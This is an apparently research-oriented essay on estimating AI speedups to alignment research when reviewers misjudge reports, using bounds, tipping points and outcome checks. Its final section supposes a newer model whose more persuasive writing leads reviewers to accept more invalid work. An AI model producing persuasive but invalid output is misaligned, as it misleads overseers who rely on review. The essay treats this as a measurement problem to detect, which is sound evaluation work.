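The work had changed in the meantime. The team had been testing many small variations of an algorithm on toy models, with runs that took less than an hour and fairly concrete measures of success. Agents could do much of that work. The team then moved to real models, where runs took more than three hours and results were harder to interpret, so it had to think carefully about which variations to try. The researcher still considers a speedup of 3 to 5 times plausible for the earlier work, but had generalised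 too far from it.

As in the earlier example of benchmarked and judgement-heavy work, a large speedup on routine tasks gives a much smaller overall speedup when other tasks take up much of the time.

Both estimates were one person's forecasts about a single project, so they are weak evidence of the average speedup in alignment research. But they show that a self-report can become outdated within months even if the tools stay the same. A survey should therefore ask what kinds of work respondents did and how many hours each took, so that organisers don't apply a speedup from work on toy models to research that depends more on judgement.

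METR recommends asking managers or productivity researchers about the value colleagues produce, which would at least separate the reviewer from the producer. It also suggests taking AI away from some respondents for a month, so that their answers about what they would sacrifice to keep it have real consequences.

Organisers of a speedup trial could also ask participants to estimate their own speedups, then compare the estimates with the trial's result after correcting it with outcome checks. If participants reported a speedup of 3 and the corrected result was 1.5, their estimates would be double the corrected result. Dividing by 2 would then be a reasonable first correction to estimates from colleagues who did similar work and answered the same question at about the same time.

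## Bounding the speedup when the bias is unknown

When organisers can check little or none of the rated work, they don't know how often reviewers were wrong, so they can't calculate a single corrected speedup. They can still calculate the lowest and highest speedups that fit the reviewers' decisions, given what they assume about the reviewers.

### Worst-case bounds

In the example trial, reviewers accepted 42 of 100 unassisted reports and 90 of 200 AI-assisted ones. If we assume nothing about the reviewers, any number of reports in each arm could be valid. The speedup could be zero if no AI-assisted reports are valid, or arbitrarily large if almost no unassisted reports are valid. A larger trial would not narrow this range.

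Horowitz and Manski (1995), in *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data*, show that data with errors can often put limits on a quantity even when they can't determine its value. A simple way to get such limits here is to assume a maximum share of wrong decisions. If reviewers misjudge at most 25% of the reports in each arm, between 17 and 67 of the unassisted reports are valid, and between 40 and 140 of the AI-assisted ones. The speedup is then between 40/67 and 140/17, or 0.60 and 8.2.

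This range is so wide because its ends assume unusual patterns of reviewer error. At the lower end, every mistake about AI-assisted work is a false acceptance and every mistake about unassisted work is a false rejection. At the upper end, the reverse holds. A stricter limit narrows the range but may exclude the true speedup. With a limit of 10%, the range is 1.35 to 3.44, which excludes the true value of 1.25 because reviewers actually misjudge 25% of the AI-assisted reports.

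Real studies have the same difficulty. *Causal Inference with Differential Measurement Error* (Imai and Yamamoto, 2010) reanalysed an experiment from São Tomé and Príncipe in which 148 groups of citizens, each with a randomly assigned leader, discussed how the government should spend money. Groups whose leaders said they preferred major roads to village roads chose major roads 71% of the time, compared with 51% for other groups. But the leaders stated their preferences about a week after the discussions, so some may have adopted their group's view.

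If we assume only that the leaders' statements were better than guesses, the effect of a leader's preference could be anywhere from −0.86 to 1, where 1 means that groups always follow their leader. Imai and Yamamoto then assumed that leaders misreported their preference only if their group had disagreed with it, and used a survey from before the discussions in which 19% of citizens preferred major roads. This narrowed the range to between −0.75 and −0.46, so the effect had the opposite sign to the uncorrected result. They call the use of this survey tenuous because leaders may differ from other citizens, but the example shows how much outside information can narrow a bound.

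A speedup trial needs different formulas from that experiment because the error is in the outcome (whether a report is valid) rather than in the treatment (what leaders wanted). Organisers can still narrow the range in the same way, by adding assumptions one at a time.

### Narrowing the range with assumptions

Organisers probably know more about how reviewers judge unassisted research, because people have reviewed it for much longer. Suppose they are confident that sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9 in the unassisted arm, which implies 40 valid reports there. Each row of the table below adds an assumption to those in the rows above it.

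| Assumption | Possible speedups |
|---|---|
| None | 0 to unlimited |
| 40 unassisted reports are valid | 0 to 5 |
| Sensitivity with AI is 0.9 | 0 to 2.5 |
| Specificity with AI is at most 0.9 | 0 to 2.19 |
| Specificity with AI is at least 0.6 | 0.50 to 2.19 |
| Specificity with AI is at least 0.7 | 1.25 to 2.19 |

The limit of 2.5 applies if all 90 acceptances are correct, since reviewers with a sensitivity of 0.9 would then have accepted 90 of 100 valid reports. The next row assumes only that reviewers are at least as likely to accept an invalid report when AI helped write it as when it did not. This assumption is plausible but not certain.

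The lower limit depends almost entirely on how low the specificity could be. With the other assumptions fixed, specificities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 for AI-assisted work give speedups of 2.19, 1.79, 1.25 and 0.50, respectively. Each 0.1 drop in specificity lowers the speedup by more than the previous one, because a lower estimate of the number of valid reports means there are more invalid ones that reviewers could accept by mistake.

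A specificity of 0.9 in both arms is one end of this range, not a neutral starting point. *How far from non-differential does exposure or disease misclassification* (2008), a brief report in epidemiology, advises against assuming equal error rates by default, as do Goldstein and colleagues.

Organisers might find it easier to bound the difference in error rates between the arms than the error rates themselves. Schultzberg shows that unequal accuracy can shift a measured difference in pass rates by at most the gap in sensitivity or the gap in specificity, whichever is larger. If neither gap exceeds 20 percentage points in the example trial, this rule gives a speedup between 0.94 and 3.44. Applying the same limits directly to the correction formula gives a slightly narrower range of 1.07 to 3.21, because error rates are then also restricted to between 0% and 100%.

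VanderWeele and Li use a simpler rule, dividing the measured ratio by the largest ratio of error rates, but the resulting bound can be wrong when AI lowers the share of valid reports. With a specificity of 0.6, reviewers would accept invalid AI-assisted reports four times as often as invalid unassisted ones, and the rule would give a lower bound of 0.54 on the speedup, which is above the correct value of 0.50.

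### Finding the tipping point

Organisers can start with a conclusion, such as "AI increased the output of valid research", and calculate the reviewer error rate at which it would no longer hold, called the *tipping point*. This is an alternative to choosing a range of error rates and calculating the speedup for each.

Imai and Yamamoto calculated tipping points for four of the questions that the groups discussed. For one question, the conclusion that leaders swayed their groups towards their own preference was safe only if the probability of misreporting stayed below 0.2%, but for another that probability could be as high as 24.6%. A larger effect was not always more robust. The uncorrected effect was 0.50 for the question of whether to fund hospitals or clinics, which had a tipping point of 14.2%, but only 0.35 for the question about primary or secondary schools, which had the tipping point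 of 24.6%.

In the example trial, a speedup of 1 means 40 valid reports in each arm, or a valid share of 20% with AI. In general, let q be the valid share with AI that gives the speedup of interest, a the share of AI-assisted reports that reviewers accepted, and Se their sensitivity. The false-acceptance rate at the tipping point is

(a − Se · q) / (1 − q).

For the example trial, this is (0.45 − 0.9 × 0.2)/0.8, or about 34%. Organisers could report: "AI increased the output of valid research unless reviewers wrongly accepted more than about 34% of invalid AI-assisted reports. This assumes that they wrongly accepted 10% of invalid unassisted reports and recognised 90% of valid reports in both arms."

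They should also report tipping points for stronger conclusions. The claim that AI raised valid output by at least half fails at a false-acceptance rate of 26%, and the claim that it at least doubled valid output fails at 15%. The second figure matters if a company wants to know whether alignment research is keeping pace with capabilities research that has a speedup of 2. The answer would be no if reviewers were only five percentage points more lenient towards AI-assisted work.

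The tipping point also has a margin of error, because the accepted shares partly reflect chance. Masten and Poirier (2017), in *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers*, recommend a one-sided confidence limit, since the aim is to find assumptions under which the conclusion still holds. If reports are independent, the lower 95% limit for the example trial is about 26%. A cautious organiser would therefore say that the conclusion holds up to a false-acceptance rate of 26%, rather than 34%.

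*A Model-Free and Finite-Population-Exact Framework for Randomized Experiments Subject to Outcome Misclassification* (Heng and Shaw, 2022) proposes a tipping point that doesn't require separate values for sensitivity and specificity. This tipping point, called *warning accuracy*, is the share of correct decisions at or below which the errors could overturn a conclusion. In an extreme example, one person is treated and 1,000 are not, and only the treated person has the outcome. The p-value is below 0.001, but a single wrong measurement could have produced the result.

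Heng and Shaw apply the idea to significance tests, but it also works for a speedup. Reviewers accepted 48 more reports with AI than without it, so 48 wrong decisions out of 300 could account for the apparent advantage if they all favoured the AI arm. This gives a warning accuracy of 84%. The reviewers are only 80% accurate, but some of their mistakes favoured the unassisted arm, and AI did increase valid output. A warning accuracy is easy to calculate and explain, but it can cast doubt on a correct conclusion because it is based on the assumption that every error favours the AI arm.

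### Varying sensitivity as well

Reviewers' sensitivity is also uncertain, and prejudice against AI could lower it. The table below gives the speedup for different combinations of sensitivity and specificity in the AI arm, with 40 valid reports in the unassisted arm as before. The last column shows the false-acceptance rate at which the speedup falls to 1.

| Sensitivity with AI | Specificity 0.9 | Specificity 0.8 | Specificity 0.7 | Specificity 0.6 | Tipping point |
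|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.94 | 1.56 | 1.07 | 0.42 | 31% |
| 0.9 | 2.19 | 1.79 | 1.25 | 0.50 | 34% |
| 0.8 | 2.50 | 2.08 | 1.50 | 0.63 | 36% |
| 0.6 | 3.50 | 3.13 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 41% |

Sensitivity affects the estimated speedup much more than it affects the tipping point. Assuming a sensitivity of 0.6 instead of 0.9 doubles the estimate at a specificity of 0.7, from 1.25 to 2.50, but moves the tipping point by only seven or eight percentage points. Organisers who are unsure about sensitivity can therefore be more confident that AI helped than about how much.

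A *breakdown frontier*, as Masten and Poirier call it, separates the combinations that support a conclusion from those that leave it in doubt. In the example trial, the frontier for a speedup of 1 is a straight line. For every 10 points that sensitivity falls, reviewers can wrongly accept another 2.5% of invalid AI-assisted reports before the conclusion is in doubt. Stronger claims hold for fewer combinations. In Masten and Poirier's analysis of former child soldiers' wages, weak conclusions survived failures of two assumptions at once, but some stronger ones were fairly robust only to failures of one.

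The tipping point also depends on the assumed false-acceptance rate for unassisted reports. If reviewers wrongly accept 30% of invalid unassisted reports instead of 10%, only 20 of those reports are valid, and the tipping point rises to 40%. The difference in false-acceptance rates between the arms needed to overturn the conclusion then falls from 24 percentage points to 10, even though the higher tipping point makes the conclusion look safer. A tipping point is therefore hard to interpret without the false-acceptance rate for unassisted work.

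### Where a defensible range comes from

Organisers need evidence about reviewers to decide whether a false-acceptance rate of 34% is plausible. Experiments with known answers provide some, but it isn't obvious how to apply their results to another trial. In the experiment on training with human feedback, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 18 to 24 percentage points, or by a factor of 1.5 to 1.6.

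Reviewers in the example trial wrongly accept 10% of invalid unassisted reports. Adding 18 to 24 points gives a rate of 28% to 34% for invalid AI-assisted reports, and a speedup between 0.98 and 1.37. Multiplying by 1.5 to 1.6 gives a rate of 15% or 16%, and a speedup of about 2. The experiment can't show which calculation is right for reviewers who start at 10%, so a range based on it should include both results and run from about 0.98 to 2.00, even before allowing for differences between students checking short programs and experts reviewing alignment research.

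Execution studies could provide better ranges if they reported, for each arm, how often reviewers accepted work that later failed. The study of 43 executed ideas instead reports average scores, which suit trials that compare ratings after equal hours. In such a trial, the tipping point is the AI arm's lead. If AI-assisted work scores one point higher, AI helped unless reviewers overrated that work by at least one point more than unassisted work. In the study, scores for AI ideas fell 1.35 points more after execution than scores for human ideas, which suggests that a one-point lead could easily be spurious, at least for proposals.

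A small checked sample from the trial itself is the most relevant source. Heng and Shaw suggest focusing these checks on the kinds of error that most affect the conclusion. For the claim that AI helped, these are false acceptances in the AI arm and false rejections in the unassisted arm. If the organisers have money for only 20 checks and are willing to keep their assumptions about sensitivity and the unassisted arm, they could check a random 20 of the 90 accepted AI-assisted reports.

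At the tipping point, 36 of those 90 reports, or 40%, would be valid. If 10 of the 20 pass, a standard 95% interval for the valid share is about 30% to 70%, which puts the speedup between 0.75 and 1.75. This range doesn't settle whether AI helped, but it rules out a doubling of output. The interval is fairly narrow for so few checks only because the calculation assumes the other error rates are known. The organisers could allow for uncertainty in those rates by repeating the calculation for a range of sensitivities and reporting the widest interval.

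### Wide ranges and convenient ones

A range of 0.50 to 2.19 means that AI could be halving the output of valid research or more than doubling it, but it still lets a company that commissions a trial reject some claims. If staff say in a survey that AI makes them three times as productive, their answer conflicts with the trial unless one of the assumptions is wrong. Imai and Yamamoto argue that the width of a bound shows the limits of a study's design, which a larger sample would not remove. Reporting only the measured speedup of 2.14 would hide those limits.

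The more serious objection is that analysts can choose a range that gives the conclusion they want. With the same data, an enthusiast could assume a specificity between 0.8 and 0.9 and report a speedup of 1.79 to 2.19, while a sceptic could assume 0.60 to 0.65 and report a speedup of 0.50 to 0.91. Each could cite some experiment to justify the range, and a reader who saw only one of the reports wouldn't know how much the result depended on it.

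A tipping point largely avoids this problem because nobody has to choose a range for the disputed error rate. The enthusiast and the sceptic would both calculate 34%, and could then argue about whether reviewers are that lenient. Masten and Poirier similarly say that their method avoids the usual complaint about wide bounds by making the required assumptions the main result.

Analysts still choose which assumptions to hold fixed and which conclusion to test. The fixed assumptions may matter little. For example, if the false-acceptance rate for unassisted work is 5% instead of 10%, the tipping point only moves from 34% to 32%. The choice of conclusion matters more. An analyst could report the 34% tipping point for any speedup at all, then discuss a doubling of output as if it were equally secure, even though that claim fails at 15%.

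Organisers can reduce this freedom further by publishing their assumptions before they see any ratings. They should state which speedups they will test, what range they will use for each error rate, what evidence supports that range, and what they will do if the results contradict it. For example, if reviewers accept only 25% of the AI-assisted reports and do better than chance, they can't be accepting more than 25% of the invalid ones, so the organisers should drop higher values from the range.

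Heng and Shaw show how to calculate a threshold at this stage. Researchers assume an effect, simulate the true outcomes many times, and find the minimum measurement accuracy that guarantees the right conclusion. In their simulations of a stratified trial with about 2,000 people, a true increase from 30% to 80% required 83% accuracy, but an increase from 30% to 40% required 98%.

Suppose the organisers of a speedup trial expect 40 of 100 reports to be valid without AI and 80 of 200 with it. In the worst case, 40 wrong decisions among the 300 would hide the entire speedup, so the organisers need reviewers who are right more than 87% of the time. If they doubt that their reviewers are that accurate, they can budget for outcome checks before the trial starts.

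Publishing a range early prevents people from adjusting it to the results, but it doesn't make the range correct. An organiser who expects AI to help may still choose a narrow, favourable range. A better method is to ask people who disagree about AI to each propose a range, then use the lowest and highest values proposed. The resulting range will probably be wider, and if it includes the tipping point, the organisers should say that the trial is inconclusive.

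### When a newer model is more persuasive

Even a well-supported range applies only to the kind of work the evidence covers. When a second AI judge, Gemma 4 31B, graded answers to Fiedler's biology questions, its sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.53 on Qwen 2.5's answers (95% interval 0.42 to 0.64) but only 0.18 on Gemma 3's. A range based on Qwen's answers alone would have excluded the correct value for Gemma 3's answers.

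Fiedler doesn't attribute this to persuasive writing, and human reviewers may behave differently. But people's error rates also changed in the experiment on training with human feedback.

Suppose checks on an older model show that reviewers accept 25% to 30% of invalid AI-assisted reports, which puts the speedup in the example trial between 1.25 and 1.54. The organisers then run a second trial with a newer model. It produces no more valid reports than the old one, but it writes more convincingly, so reviewers now accept 40% of the invalid reports and 105 of all 200 reports.

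If the organisers keep the old range, they will report a speedup between 1.88 and 2.12. More persuasive writing has raised both limits, so this result doesn't overlap with the earlier one. AI appears to have become much more useful, although the true speedup is still 1.25.

Here too, the tipping point can make the conclusion look more robust than it is. It rises from 34% to 43%, but the actual false-acceptance rate rises from 30% to 40%, so the margin shrinks slightly, from about four points to three.

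Ratings alone can't show whether a higher acceptance rate comes from better research or better writing. Schultzberg describes a similar problem with automated tests used to decide which software changes to release, since the link between test scores and real results can weaken unnoticed once people rely on the tests. Schultzberg proposes continuing to run real experiments on a random fraction of the approved changes.

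In a speedup trial, organisers could check a random sample of accepted reports each time researchers adopt a new model. In this example, the old range implies that 64% to 73% of the accepted AI-assisted reports are valid, but the true share is 43%. About 30 checks would usually show that the old range no longer applies.
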